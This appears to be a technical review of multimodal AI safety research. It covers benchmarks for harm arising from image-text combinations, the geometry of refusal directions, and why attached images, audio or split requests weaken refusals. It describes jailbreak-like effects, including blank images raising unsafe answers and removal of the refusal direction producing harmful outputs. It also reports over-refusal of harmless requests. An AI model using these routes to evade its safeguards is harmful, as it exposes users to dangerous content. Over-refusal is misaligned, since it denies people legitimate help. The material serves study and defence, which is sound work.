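The researchers tested 17 models, the newest of which, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. For five models, they plotted accuracy on different combinations of safe and unsafe content. Accuracy was about 90% when the image, the text and their combined meaning were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when a safe image and safe text were unsafe together. The models also tended to mark safe and borderline messages as unsafe when either the image or the text was unsafe on its own.

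The 20% to 55% figure has attracted the most attention, but it is based on few items. The researchers' agreement statistics list 126 pairs of grades for this pattern. Three graders produce three pairs per item, so the pattern probably has only about 40 items, and a score of 50% could easily be off by 15 points. The selection process may be one reason there are so few. GPT-4o graded the candidates first, and the researchers used its grades to choose 10,000 for human grading. If GPT-4o graded subtle harmful combinations as safe, some may never have reached a human.

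In a simpler test that counted borderline items as safe, the best model's F1 was 74.6%, compared with 91% for the human graders. On three older test sets, the best models score above 95%. Those sets contain only unsafe items, so a model that calls everything unsafe gets a perfect score, which weakens Palaskar and colleagues' reading of the gap as a sign that VLSU is harder. GLM-4.1V had the highest F1 on two of the older sets but the lowest on VLSU, at 51.9%, where calling every item unsafe would give about 49%.

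To find out where the errors came from, the researchers had models grade each image alone, each text alone and then the pair. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had graded both the image and the text correctly on their own. In the rest, it had misgraded only the image, only the text or both, and for most models these three groups were about equal in size. GPT-4o had misgraded both in 41% of its errors.

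Palaskar and colleagues conclude that poor image reading can't explain the 34%, which seems too strong. A model can correctly grade a photograph of painkillers as safe without recognizing that it shows painkillers, and it would then get the dosage question wrong because it misread the packet. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask the model what the picture shows as well as whether it is safe.

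Instructing models to describe the image, summarize the text and then assess the two together helped the weaker ones. GPT-4o's F1 on the three grades rose from 45.8% to 54.4%, and the small Qwen2.5-VL 7B's rose from 42.3% to 51.4%. The scores of three stronger models rose or fell by a point or less. The weaker models could evidently combine the inputs more than they did by default, but no model given the instruction scored above 65.3%, which Gemini 2.5 reached without it.

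Grading a message is a different task from answering it. The researchers also gave two models the messages to answer, once with an instruction to be harmless and once with an instruction to be helpful, and measured how often they refused:

| Model and instruction | Safe messages refused | Borderline messages refused | Unsafe messages refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, harmless | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
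| Gemini 1.5, helpful | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, harmless | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, helpful | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

For Gemini, the instruction acted like a change in the refusal threshold. It raised or lowered refusals for all three grades, so when Gemini handled borderline messages better, it also answered nearly half of the unsafe ones. Qwen did worse on every grade when told to be helpful, which a change in threshold cannot explain.

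### CSR-Bench: the same request in one sentence

A model that fails on a photograph paired with a question may have failed to connect them, or it may not recognize the danger however the request is presented. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes with a text-only baseline, using Gemini to merge each picture and question into a single sentence with the same meaning. The pharmacy example would become "How many of these painkillers can my daughter have in a day?" Because the sentence already combines the picture and the question, a model that fails on it is failing for some reason other than an inability to connect them.

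The benchmark has four dimensions:

| Dimension | Items | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,087 | Recognizes harm that neither the picture nor the text shows alone |
| Over-rejection | 296 | Answers a request whose alarming words the picture makes harmless |
| Bias | 378 | Declines to judge people's character or prospects by their appearance |
| Hallucination | 1,411 images with four questions each | Sticks to the picture when the text is misleading |

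In total, there are 7,405 pairs of image and text. Material for the safety part was hard to find. When the researchers filtered an existing safety dataset of about 80,000 samples for harmless pictures with harmless text, only 40 were left. They created the rest by rewriting requests and generating new scenes, such as two household chemicals that shouldn't be mixed.

Twelve of the 13 models with a published comparison were less safe with the picture than with the merged sentence, by between 0.2 points (Qwen3-VL-8B) and 13.8 points (Ovis2.5-9B). The exception, MiniCPM-4.5, did 4.7 points better with the picture. These differences were much smaller than the failure rates on the merged sentences. Models scored between 40.2% and 70.5% on those sentences, so even the best one mishandled almost three in ten dangerous requests that contained no picture. These models seem to have more trouble recognizing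 an implied danger than connecting the picture to the words.

The drop may also be somewhat overstated. For part of the safety set, Liu and colleagues kept only pairs for which Qwen2.5-VL 7B had given an unsafe or doubtful answer when the picture was included. This selection lowers later scores with pictures, at least for that model and probably for similar ones. The text-only comparisons for over-rejection are less usable because they don't match the main results. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 63.1% in one and 84.1% in the other.

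Liu and colleagues report only limited safety gains from larger models, though their results show increases of about 7 to 9 percentage points in three model families. Safety rose from 47.9% to 56.8% between the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, from 43.0% to 49.8% between the 8- and 14-billion versions of InternVL3, and from 61.2% to 70.3% between the 4- and 8-billion versions of Qwen3-VL. The choice of model family matters more. Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B are about the same size, but their safety scores differ by 34 points.

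Much of that difference may come from readiness to refuse:

| Model | Dangerous requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.3% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 36.2% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 93.4% |

Qwen3-VL-8B had the best safety score of all 16 models and the worst score on harmless requests. Its reasoning version answered far more of the harmless requests but was less safe. An operator who chose by safety score alone would get a model that refuses more than a third of harmless requests that sound harmful. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as safe as Qwen3-VL-8B and refused the fewest harmless requests.

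### Harmful cues among harmless material

A message can also contain one plainly harmful part among harmless ones. *Multi2AV-Safety* calls this diluted harm, and distinguishes it from composed harm, in which every part is harmless alone, and full harm, in which every part is harmful. Of its 11,024 requests for videos with sound, 7,224 are diluted, 1,450 are composed and 2,350 are full. The benchmark tests guards on requests to video generators, so the rates may not carry over to chatbots.

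In a controlled comparison, researchers added harmless inputs of other types to the same harmful input. The share of requests flagged fell from 79% to 60% for Qwen3-Omni, used as a guard, and from 73% to 56% for GuardReasoner-Omni. The harmful input was unchanged, so these guards seem to treat harmless inputs as offsetting the harm.

If a separate filter checks each input and the system blocks the request when any filter flags one, adding harmless inputs can't hide a harmful one. But this arrangement misses harm that appears only when inputs are read together, unless a filter wrongly flags an input that is harmless on its own. A system that has to catch both kinds of harm needs a joint check as well as the separate ones, and the additional filters bring more false alarms.

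The researchers tried to train both abilities into one guard, PerceptGuard. During training it scores the risk of each input alone and of the whole request, from 0 to 1, and a penalty applies whenever the scores break one of these conditions:

| Kind of request | Condition on the risk of the whole |
|---|---|
| Composed harm | At least 0.2 above the riskiest single input |
| Diluted harm with one harmful input | No more than 0.05 below that input |
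| Harmless parts, harmless whole | No more than 0.05 above the riskiest single input |

Adding these penalties raised recall on the benchmark from 71.4% to 76.2%. Further training on written explanations and on the attacker's intent raised it to 86.1%. The finished guard wrongly flagged 8.6% of 550 harmless requests, compared with 24.0% for GuardReasoner-Omni. It also did better than the other guards on harmless messages with alarming parts in MMSafeAware, though colour statistics alone can separate safe from unsafe items in that test set.

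### When the right answer is unclear

Text that refers to a picture often has no correct label, although the table and benchmarks so far have assumed that every message has one. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "how do I buy this" with a photograph of several objects. If one object is legal and another isn't, the meaning of the request is unclear until someone knows which object "this" refers to.

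Chi and colleagues attributed their guard's much better performance on answers than on requests to this ambiguity. Its recall was 62.3% on requests and 91.6% on answers, and its false positive rate was 5.2% on requests and 1.6% on answers. An answer usually resolves the ambiguity because it has to name an object or give instructions for one, so they recommended checking the answer in such cases. The guard also had nearly twice as many training examples for answers as for requests, so ambiguity may not account for the whole difference. Not every guard is better at checking answers. Llama Guard 4, for example, had low recall on answers after a single image.

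Even if its answer will be checked, the chatbot still has to decide what to write. If the customer's photograph shows a shelf with vitamin sweets next to painkillers, the best reply to "How many of these can she have?" is probably "Which ones do you mean?" Asking takes the customer a few seconds, but a wrong guess would be worse than that delay, and refusing is unhelpful to everyone who meant something harmless.

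VLSU's borderline grade partly deals with this, because it gives graders somewhere to put a message that mentions harm without wanting it. They could also choose "not sure". Even so, they disagreed a good deal, and not mainly about joint harm:

| Image | Text | Combination | Agreement between two graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | 94% |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | 83% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 79% |
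| Safe | Borderline | Borderline | 62% |
| Borderline | Borderline | Unsafe | 54% |

People apparently had little difficulty judging two safe parts that make an unsafe whole once they saw both. They had difficulty telling borderline from unsafe content, which requires deciding what the writer wants. Palaskar and colleagues put chance agreement at 1 in 16, but two people choosing at random among four options agree 1 time in 4, so the 54% agreement is less impressive than it looks. The 91% human score is also inflated, because each grader's vote counted towards the majority label it was compared with.

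A model that scored well below 91% may therefore have lost some points on messages that trained people disagree about, a disagreement hidden by the majority label. A test could report results separately for messages on which all the graders agreed, where a model's errors would be much harder to excuse.

Benchmarks also differ in which replies they accept. VLSU treats a photograph of a rooftop, sent with a remark about wondering how falling feels, as a sign of possible self-harm. If a chatbot replies with concern and suggests someone to call, VLSU's test of answers would probably lower the model's score, because the test counts refusals and this reply isn't one. CSR-Bench also accepts warnings and safe alternatives, so it would pass the reply. CSR-Bench's rule is closer to what a person in that situation needs.

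The check on CSR-Bench's own labels was lighter. Three graduate students reviewed 100 items from each dimension and agreed with the intended label for 96% of the safety items. A few odd items remained, including a published example whose "question" is a chatbot's apology for not understanding the question. GPT-5-nano graded the models' answers and agreed with the students on all 200 sampled safety answers.

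Automatic judges did much worse on video with sound. For *Multi2AV-Safety*, three AI models judged the generated clips, and all three agreed on only 62% of them. The researchers found that the models missed harm that arose from picture and sound together, the same weakness the benchmark was meant to measure in guards. Three human experts judged all 32,592 clips instead, and all three agreed on 96%.

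## Why refusals learned on text weaken when an image or sound is added

Adding an image can weaken refusals even when the typed text already contains the whole harmful request. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave 1,110 malicious written requests to the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B. With the text alone, 1.91% of its answers were unsafe. This rose to 61.53% with a harmless photograph attached and 56.87% with a blank image. When the researchers replaced the photograph with a written caption, 5.52% of the answers were unsafe, far fewer than with the blank image.

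The size of the effect depends heavily on the requests. On a second set, written by people to get around safeguards, a blank image raised the share of LLaVA's answers that were unsafe only from 12.73% to 23.94%. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) reports a rise from 15% to 34% for the same model on another 100 requests.

Liu, Shang and colleagues called the problem "safety alignment degradation" and proposed an explanation that much of the later work builds on. Developers train the image encoder and the backbone separately, so a request with an image is represented in a different region of the backbone's internal space from the typed requests used to train it to refuse. In plots of three models' internal vectors, inputs with and without an image formed separate clusters. But this separation alone doesn't explain why the model answers more often rather than refusing more often.

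### Refusal as a position

At each layer, the backbone holds a vector for every token. Researchers usually study the vector of the last input token, because by then it has gathered information about the whole request and the model is about to start its answer. If this vector lies far enough in a particular direction, the model tends to refuse. To find the direction, researchers average the vectors of harmful typed requests that the model refused, average those of harmless typed requests, and take the difference of the means:

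*d* = (refused mean − harmless mean) ÷ length of that difference

The division gives *d* a length of 1. The position of any request, with vector *h*, is its projection onto that direction:

position = (*h* − harmless mean) · *d*

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The refusal boundary is the position past which the model refuses.

Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but the pharmacy example needs only two. Suppose ordinary typed questions average (1, 2) and refused dosage questions average (7, 10). The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so *d* is (0.6, 0.8). Measured along *d* from the ordinary average, the average dosage question has position 6 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 10. If the boundary is at 6, the chatbot refuses it. Suppose a customer then sends a photograph of the same question, and its vector is (8, 3). This differs from the ordinary average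 by (7, 1), so its position is 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5. That is just short of the boundary, so the chatbot gives a dosage.

The photograph moved the question by (1, −7), which is 5 units backwards along the refusal direction and 5 units at right angles to it. Only the backward movement affects refusal. A photograph at (11, 7) would also lie some distance from the typed question, but its position along the refusal direction would still be 10 and the chatbot would refuse. A large modality gap therefore doesn't harm safety if it is at right angles to the refusal direction. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) uses a similar plane to study real models. It takes the refusal direction from typed requests and estimates the drift from inputs with the same meaning in different channels.

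### Where real requests land

The 972 paired requests in *MMALIGNER*, the study behind the drop in refusals described at the start, test this account. For the four open models, Zhang and colleagues also measured how many harmful requests lay inside the refusal boundary, meaning on the side where the model refuses:

| Model | Refused, text | Refused, with picture | Inside boundary, text | Inside boundary, with picture |
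|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 41.56% | 0.62% | 31.89% | 0.00% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35% | 4.01% | 31.79% | 0.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00% | 49.79% | 91.56% | 42.59% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.23% | 49.28% | 88.99% | 51.85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% | Needs internal access | Needs internal access |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% | Needs internal access | Needs internal access |

(The 0.01% for LLaVA-NeXT would be a tenth of one request, so it is presumably a slip.)

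The researchers worked at the layer where harmful and harmless typed requests differed most. For each of 20 harmless requests, they searched for the smallest push along the refusal direction that made the model refuse. They used the median of those pushes as the boundary.

When a picture is included, the share of harmful requests inside the boundary is within about 7 percentage points of the refusal rate in every open model. The match is looser for text alone. LLaVA's refusal rate is about 10 points above the share inside the boundary, and Llama's is about 13 points below it. Zhang and colleagues attribute LLaVA's low share to a boundary that lies slightly too far along the direction, but that would make Llama's share too low as well, and it is too high. These percentages are also totals, so they don't show that the requests outside the boundary are the ones the model answered.

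To test whether a request's position causes refusal or is only correlated with it, the researchers took 50 harmless requests with pictures for each open model and shifted the requests' vectors. Shifting them towards the boundary made the models refuse 68% to 92% of the requests. An equal shift at right angles to that direction caused refusals in 0% to 18% of cases, and a shift in the opposite direction did so in 0% to 8%.

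The high refusal rates are partly a product of the method. The size of the push was the median needed to make the model refuse a harmless request, so it should cause refusals for about half of any similar group. The main evidence is the difference between directions. It is strong for Qwen2.5-VL and Llama, where pushes in the other two directions caused no refusals, and weaker for LLaVA-NeXT, which refused 18% of requests after a push at right angles.

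This experiment shows that the backbone can still refuse when a picture is present, and that movement along a direction learned from text is enough to trigger a refusal. It doesn't show that the model answers harmful requests because they fall short of the refusal boundary. Testing that would require moving those requests across the boundary and checking whether refusals return. Zhang and colleagues propose a repair that trains the model to do roughly this, and refusals rise.

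### How much of the text mechanism survives

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the mechanism learned on text stays intact and that harmful requests with pictures don't reach it. However, they use one direction for both kinds of input but estimate a separate threshold for each, because the push needed to cause a refusal differs. They also measure the position of a request with a picture relative to the average harmless request with a picture. Their evidence therefore supports a shared direction better than it supports a fixed boundary.

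A separate threshold doesn't by itself mean that the boundary moved, though. In the pharmacy example, suppose the boundary stays at 6, measured from ordinary typed questions, and consider what photographs might do to the averages:

| Effect of using photographs | Ordinary questions | Dosage questions | Chatbot's behaviour | Push needed to make it refuse an ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
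| All questions move backwards | −5 | 5 | Answers both | 11 |
| The two groups move closer together | 2 | 4 | Answers both | 4 |
| All questions move forwards | 7 | 8 | Refuses both | None |

If all questions move backwards, adding 5 to every photographed question restores the original positions. If the groups move closer together, no fixed correction works well, because individual questions vary around the averages and a correction large enough to move the dosage questions over the boundary also moves many ordinary ones over it. Under Zhang and colleagues' method, dosage questions would fall outside the boundary in both cases. A direct test of their claim is to add each threshold to the position of the corresponding harmless average and check that the totals agree. Here −5 + 11 and 2 + 4 both equal 6, so they do.

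In their plots of the four models, harmful requests with pictures lie much closer to harmless requests than text-only harmful requests do, which fits the second row of the table. A model in that state can still refuse, but it has lost some of the information it uses to determine when to refuse.

The evidence from D'Incà and colleagues fits the third row better. They took refusal directions from typed requests alone and used them while three models described safe and unsafe images. The method strengthens whatever part of a vector already lies along the refusal direction:

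new vector = *h* + α × (*h* · *d*) × *d*

Here α sets the strength of the push. In the vast majority of layers, the models then refused more of the unsafe images than the safe ones, so the direction learned from text also works on images. But safe images also leaned towards refusal, most of all in Gemma3, which explains why a push at the wrong layer made that model refuse nearly everything. Increasing α made Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 refuse more unsafe images, but also more safe ones.

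One measure of the problem is how much more closely unsafe images align with the refusal direction, on average, than safe images do. This difference was near zero in Gemma3 and only slightly higher in the other two models. Subtracting the component that the images had in common increased the difference in all three.

This seems to conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose harmful requests fell on the answering side, partly because the two groups measured from different starting points. D'Incà and colleagues first used raw vectors, which include everything that pictures have in common, while Zhang and colleagues measured from the average harmless request with a picture, which removes those shared features. The models, layers and tasks also differ. Both groups found that adding pictures makes harmful and harmless inputs harder to tell apart along the refusal direction, which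 seems the safer conclusion. Whether pictures as a whole lean towards answering or refusing probably has to be checked for each model.

### Requests divided between inputs

A model that also takes audio and video offers a better comparison, because researchers can send it the same request in many forms. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) made 11 versions each of 520 harmful and 500 harmless requests. Some versions carried the whole request in one channel, as text, speech, or an image or video of the written words. Others split the request between channels, so the model had to combine the parts.

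Qwen2.5-Omni refused more than 90% of harmful requests presented in any single channel. When requests were split between text and another channel, the model refused 83.7% with audio, 78.9% with an image, and 74.2% with video. MiniCPM-o-2.6's refusal rate fell to about 50% on split requests. For these models, an image or recording doesn't weaken refusals much if it spells out the whole request.

To follow refusals through the layers, Wang and colleagues used a scale on which the average harmless typed request is 0 and the average harmful one is 1. If *v* is the difference of the means before the division by its length, then:

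relative position = (*h* − harmless mean) · *v* ÷ |*v*|²

The photographed question in the pharmacy example scores 0.5 on this scale, since (7, 1) · (6, 8) is 50 and |*v*|² is 100. In Qwen2.5-Omni, scores for harmful requests in a single channel stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. Scores for requests split across channels rose to about 0.95 by layer 12, then dropped sharply and recovered only to about 0.7. The model seems to represent the harm in its early layers and then partly lose that representation. The researchers call this loss "mid-layer dissolution".

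They then computed a separate difference of means for each kind of input and compared it with the one from text. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and a length ratio of 1 means that harmful and harmless requests are as far apart as in text:

| Input | Cosine with text direction | Length relative to text |
|---|---|---|
| Image of the written words | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| Speech | 0.974 | 1.007 |
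| Video of the written words | 0.896 | 0.853 |
| Text combined with another channel | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.45 to 0.72 |

By one calculation, length accounts for 88.3% of the variation in refusal strength, and direction accounts for 9.8%. On divided requests, the harmful and harmless groups mostly move closer together, as in the second row of the pharmacy table.

The same result could occur if the model sometimes fails to connect the parts of a divided request. Suppose it connects them 60% of the time and otherwise treats the request as a harmless fragment. The average difference would then shrink to about 60% of its length and keep its direction, even though refusal itself had not changed. Wang and colleagues found that divided requests had internal vectors similar to those of the typed originals, with cosines of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 in the layers they describe. This is some evidence that the model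 connected the parts, but requests with different meanings can also have similar vectors. Scoring only the requests whose parts the model demonstrably connected would settle whether failed connections explain the result.

### Removing the direction from speech models

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) ran the opposite experiment from Zhang and colleagues, using speech. They removed the refusal direction from harmful requests to test whether the model still depended on it to refuse. A synthetic voice read the requests from 588 harmful texts, each paired with a harmless text on the same subject.

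One study of five models measured refusal by the first word of the response, using the natural logarithm of the ratio between the total probability of openings such as "Sorry" and that of openings such as "Sure". In Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful requests averaged 6.85, so a refusal opening was typically about 940 times as likely as a compliant one. Removing the refusal direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered the score to −0.25, which is close to even odds. Removing the corresponding direction from the audio vectors where they enter the backbone changed the score by only 0.013. In all five models, the largest effects were in the middle and later layers of the backbone.

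The researchers derived one direction from typed requests and another from spoken requests. On spoken requests, removing the text direction had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction. On typed requests, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. This is good evidence that refusals of speech rely on what the backbone learned from text. The model may convert speech into an internal transcript, since every recording was a plain reading of a text.

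Differences in phrasing complicate the idea of a single refusal direction with a boundary. The harmless texts followed templates while the harmful ones were phrased naturally, so the difference between their means would capture phrasing as well as harm. When the researchers derived the direction again with naturally phrased harmless texts, removing it lowered the score by only 1.79, compared with 7.10 for the original direction. Any refusal direction derived from two sets of text with different styles has this weakness.

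A change in the score also didn't always change the answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's, even though their scores fell by similar amounts. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher scores, so their scores may have stayed high enough for them to refuse. They may also have other mechanisms for refusing, in which case the score alone can't describe their behaviour.

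### Does a larger modality gap make models less safe?

In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) compared the size of the modality gap, whatever its direction, with safety across five open models. At each layer, they calculated how much the image and text vectors differed in average and spread, then combined the results into one number. To measure safety, they gave the models 750 harmful prompts with matching images and counted the unsafe answers.

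Models with a larger gap gave more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means no such relationship. The correlation was 0.78 when the gap was measured after pretraining, the stage that teaches the connector to link images with captions. The gaps at the two stages had a correlation of 0.93, so a model that starts with a large gap tends to keep it.

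This is weak evidence because it comes from only five models. With so few, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of at least 0.71, positive or negative, nearly one time in five. The models also aren't independent, since two are versions of LLaVA. Even a well-established correlation might not mean that the gap affects safety. A developer that trains its connector on more and better data might get both a smaller gap and a safer model.

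Yang and colleagues changed the gap directly. In LLaVA, the distances between image and text vectors were more than 30 times those between text vectors. They added a penalty to pretraining that pulled image vectors towards text vectors, and unsafe answers fell by as much as 16.3%, even though they had added no safety examples. This is much better evidence than the correlation that the gap matters. But it doesn't show that the gap affects refusal specifically, because image vectors that resemble words may also be easier for the backbone to understand.

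Only movement along the refusal direction should matter, so the overall gap is at best a rough guide to safety. It would be more informative to report how much of the gap lies along that direction and how far apart harmful and harmless inputs remain.

### Does the model fail to notice the harm?

A model can't recognize a harmful request in a picture if it can't make out what the picture shows. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash as judges, and these nearly always found the same intent in both versions of a request. This shows that the pictures preserve the meaning for a strong model, but LLaVA may still be unable to read them.

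The second check deals with that by having GPT-5.4-mini sort the responses that weren't refusals by whether they addressed the harmful request fully, partly or not at all. Most addressed it at least partly, but the share that did so fully varied by model. It was 79.76% for Llama 3.2 Vision but only 25.00% for LLaVA-NeXT, where another 68.75% addressed the request partly. A partial answer could come from a model that only partly understood the request. The percentages also seem to come from a sample. Qwen2.5-VL's figures don't fit the roughly 488 requests it didn't refuse, but they fit 86 answers exactly. With 86 answers, its figure of 69.77% for full answers could be off by about 10 points.

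Unsafe answers to harmful text requests rise even when the added image is blank. This is harder to explain as a failure to notice the harm, because the request is in plain text and the image contains nothing to misread. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that much of the evidence for such a failure comes from tests that move the harmful part of a request from the text into an image. These tests change the wording as well as adding an image, and an image can't easily convey an abstract harm such as fraud.

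Wei and colleagues kept the harmful text unchanged and added various images. In the internal representations of three models, harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered formed three separate groups. Many of the harmful answers also included warnings about risk or illegality. Wei and colleagues conclude from this that models recognize the harm but still fail to refuse.

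In LLaVA, clearer harmful images produced more harmful answers than the same images under heavy noise. If the model had merely failed to detect the harm, it should have become safer as the picture became clearer. The separate groups are weaker evidence, because a model can contain information without using it. Foo and Lee found that harmful and harmless speech was almost perfectly separable at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, yet removing the direction there barely affected refusal. The warnings are also a loose measure, because Wei and colleagues found them by searching for keywords, and a model might add a caution by default.

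If Wei and colleagues are right, recognizing harm and deciding to refuse lie along two different directions. Zhang and colleagues combine the two by subtracting the model's representations of harmless requests from those of refused harmful ones. A request could then score low on their scale either because the model didn't recognize the harm or because it recognized the harm but didn't refuse.

Models can also recognize harmful content in a video and still give harmful answers about it. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) asked six open models to label and summarize harmful videos, and average accuracy on the labels ranged from 81% to 96%. When harmful videos were paired with harmless-sounding questions on the same topic, 48.33% of the answers were harmful. With openly harmful questions, that share fell to 35.84%, and refusals rose from 14.22% to 53.05%. More accurate labelling didn't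 consistently go with safer answers. InternVL3.5 had the most accurate labels, at 95.5%, but gave harmful answers to 49.1% of the harmless-sounding questions.

In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless-sounding question was further from refusal than a harmful typed question alone. When the question with the video was also harmful, the combination was still further from refusal than the typed question in four models but closer in two, so adding a video doesn't always push a request away from refusal. None of the four conditions used a harmless video, so the results can't separate the effect of the video's harmful content from the effect of adding any video. A model that labels a video correctly when asked may not check for the same things while answering another question.

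A model's failure to perceive the input seems to be a poor explanation for why blank images weaken refusals, and only a partial one for the other cases. It is most plausible when the request is split between inputs or when the model is old and small.

### Is safety training simply missing?

A lack of multimodal safety training could explain where requests fall in the model's representation space, so it doesn't compete with the geometric account in the same way. If developers teach refusal almost entirely on text, nothing in that training requires the model to represent a harmful picture near harmful text.

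*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives direct evidence. Its researchers trained two models to refuse unsafe requests, including requests to locate something in a picture, and measured positions on a scale where 0 is the average harmless typed request and 1 the average harmful one:

| Model | Harmful picture tasks, before and after | Harmless picture tasks, before and after |
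|---|---|---|
| VisionReasoner | 0.08 to 0.49 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.23 to 0.56 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

Before training, harmful and harmless picture tasks were in almost the same place in the model's internal representations. After training, the harmful tasks had moved about halfway to harmful text, while the harmless ones had moved much less. So the right examples can teach a model to separate the two groups, which correcting for the average effect of pictures could not do when they overlap this much.

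Missing examples can't be the whole explanation, however. Pan and colleagues found no safety training sets with audio, yet Qwen2.5-Omni refused all the harmful spoken requests in one of Foo and Lee's tests, and speech stayed very close to text in Wang and colleagues' measurements. Alibaba may have used unpublished audio safety data, but it seems more likely that an explicit spoken request is similar enough to the typed version for the existing refusals to work. Images of written words gave much the same results in that model. Blank images are harder to explain because refusals weakened even though the words were typed, but those results come mainly from LLaVA and closely related models. Repeating the blank-image test on Qwen2.5-Omni would show whether newer training has removed that effect or whether it disappears only when the whole input is in one modality.

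## Why a model gives one input more weight than another

Text dominance is a model's tendency to follow text when text and another input conflict. For example, a customer might photograph a packet of painkillers and type, "How many of these vitamin sweets can my daughter have?" A chatbot that relies on the photograph will refer the customer to a pharmacist, but one that relies on the words may give a number. Text dominance is common, and almost total in some speech models, but in some models and tasks the image has more influence.

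### Measuring the weight of an input

A conflict test gives a model inputs that support different answers and counts which one it follows. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, asked each question with only the image and then with only a text description. They kept the questions on which the two answers differed, supplied both inputs together, and calculated:

text preference = answers matching the text ÷ (answers matching the text + answers matching the image)

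If the pharmacy's bot follows the text in 60 of 100 conflicts, the photograph in 20 and neither in 20, its text preference is 75%, because the measure leaves out the conflicts in which it followed neither. Those can matter a good deal. Qwen2-VL-7B had a text preference of only 29% on questions about everyday photographs, yet false text cut its accuracy from 85.5% to 50.8%. Following the text in at most 29% of conflicts can't fully explain a fall of 35 points, so some of the wrong answers probably matched neither input. We also can't learn much from a conflict test about ordinary messages, in which the inputs agree.

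A removal test takes one input away and measures the change. *OmniPro* (2026), a benchmark of questions about video, tested models with sound alone, pictures alone and both together. Video-SALMONN 2+ scored 17.5 with sound, 11.0 with pictures and 22.1 with both. Qwen3-Omni scored 9.8 with sound, 20.2 with pictures and 22.6 with both. The two models score almost the same with both inputs, but video-SALMONN 2+ relies more on sound and Qwen3-Omni relies more on pictures.

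Removing an input to see how the answer changes can underestimate that input's influence when another input contains the same information. If the customer types "painkillers" and also photographs the packet, deleting the photograph may not change the answer, even if the model had read the packet. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers with and without the image, but treats the result only as an indirect sign of whether the model used the image, because the answer alone doesn't show that.

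Researchers can also trace attention, the step in each layer that determines how much each token takes from the others. Attention weights add up to 1, but they don't directly measure importance, because a token's contribution is its weight multiplied by a vector that the model computes from it. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2. Later layers can also leave the contribution unused or cancel it. To show that an input influences the answer, researchers have to change the input, or the vectors the model computes from it, and see whether the answer changes.

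### When an image and text disagree

Deng and colleagues used 5,500 questions and gave each one a true, a false and an irrelevant text, for 16,500 test items. GPT-4o wrote the true and false texts for most tasks, and a warning told the models that the text might contain errors. The table gives text preference for five of the ten models when the text was false:

| Model | Everyday photographs | Documents | Maths with diagrams | Website brands |
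|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6% | 3.2% | 29.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 18.0% | 49.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 82.7% | 47.7% | 77.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2% | 37.4% | 70.2% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 59.2% |

Which input a model follows depends almost as much on the task as on the model. In the last column, models had to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's code. The researchers had put a false brand name in the code, as phishing sites do. Seven of the ten models followed the screenshot more often than the code. Claude Haiku hardly ever followed the false code, although it nearly always followed false text about photographs.

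The weight a model gives each input depends partly on its confidence in that input. Deng and colleagues estimated this confidence from the probability a model assigned to its answer when given only one input. Models tended to follow the image when their confidence was high for the image and low for the text, and to follow the text in the opposite case. When confidence was low for both, they often gave an answer that matched neither. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) proposes that the choice depends on this relative uncertainty and on a more stable preference, defined as the input a model favors when it is equally uncertain about both.

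A small loss of image quality can therefore have a large effect. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) gradually blurred the images it gave to a Qwen3 model. Accuracy declined slowly when the model had only the image, but when the text conflicted with the image, the model switched sharply from following the image to following the text. One would expect this near the balance point if a model follows whichever input it is surer of. The pharmacy's bot might correctly name the painkillers in a slightly blurred photograph and still accept the customer's claim that they are sweets.

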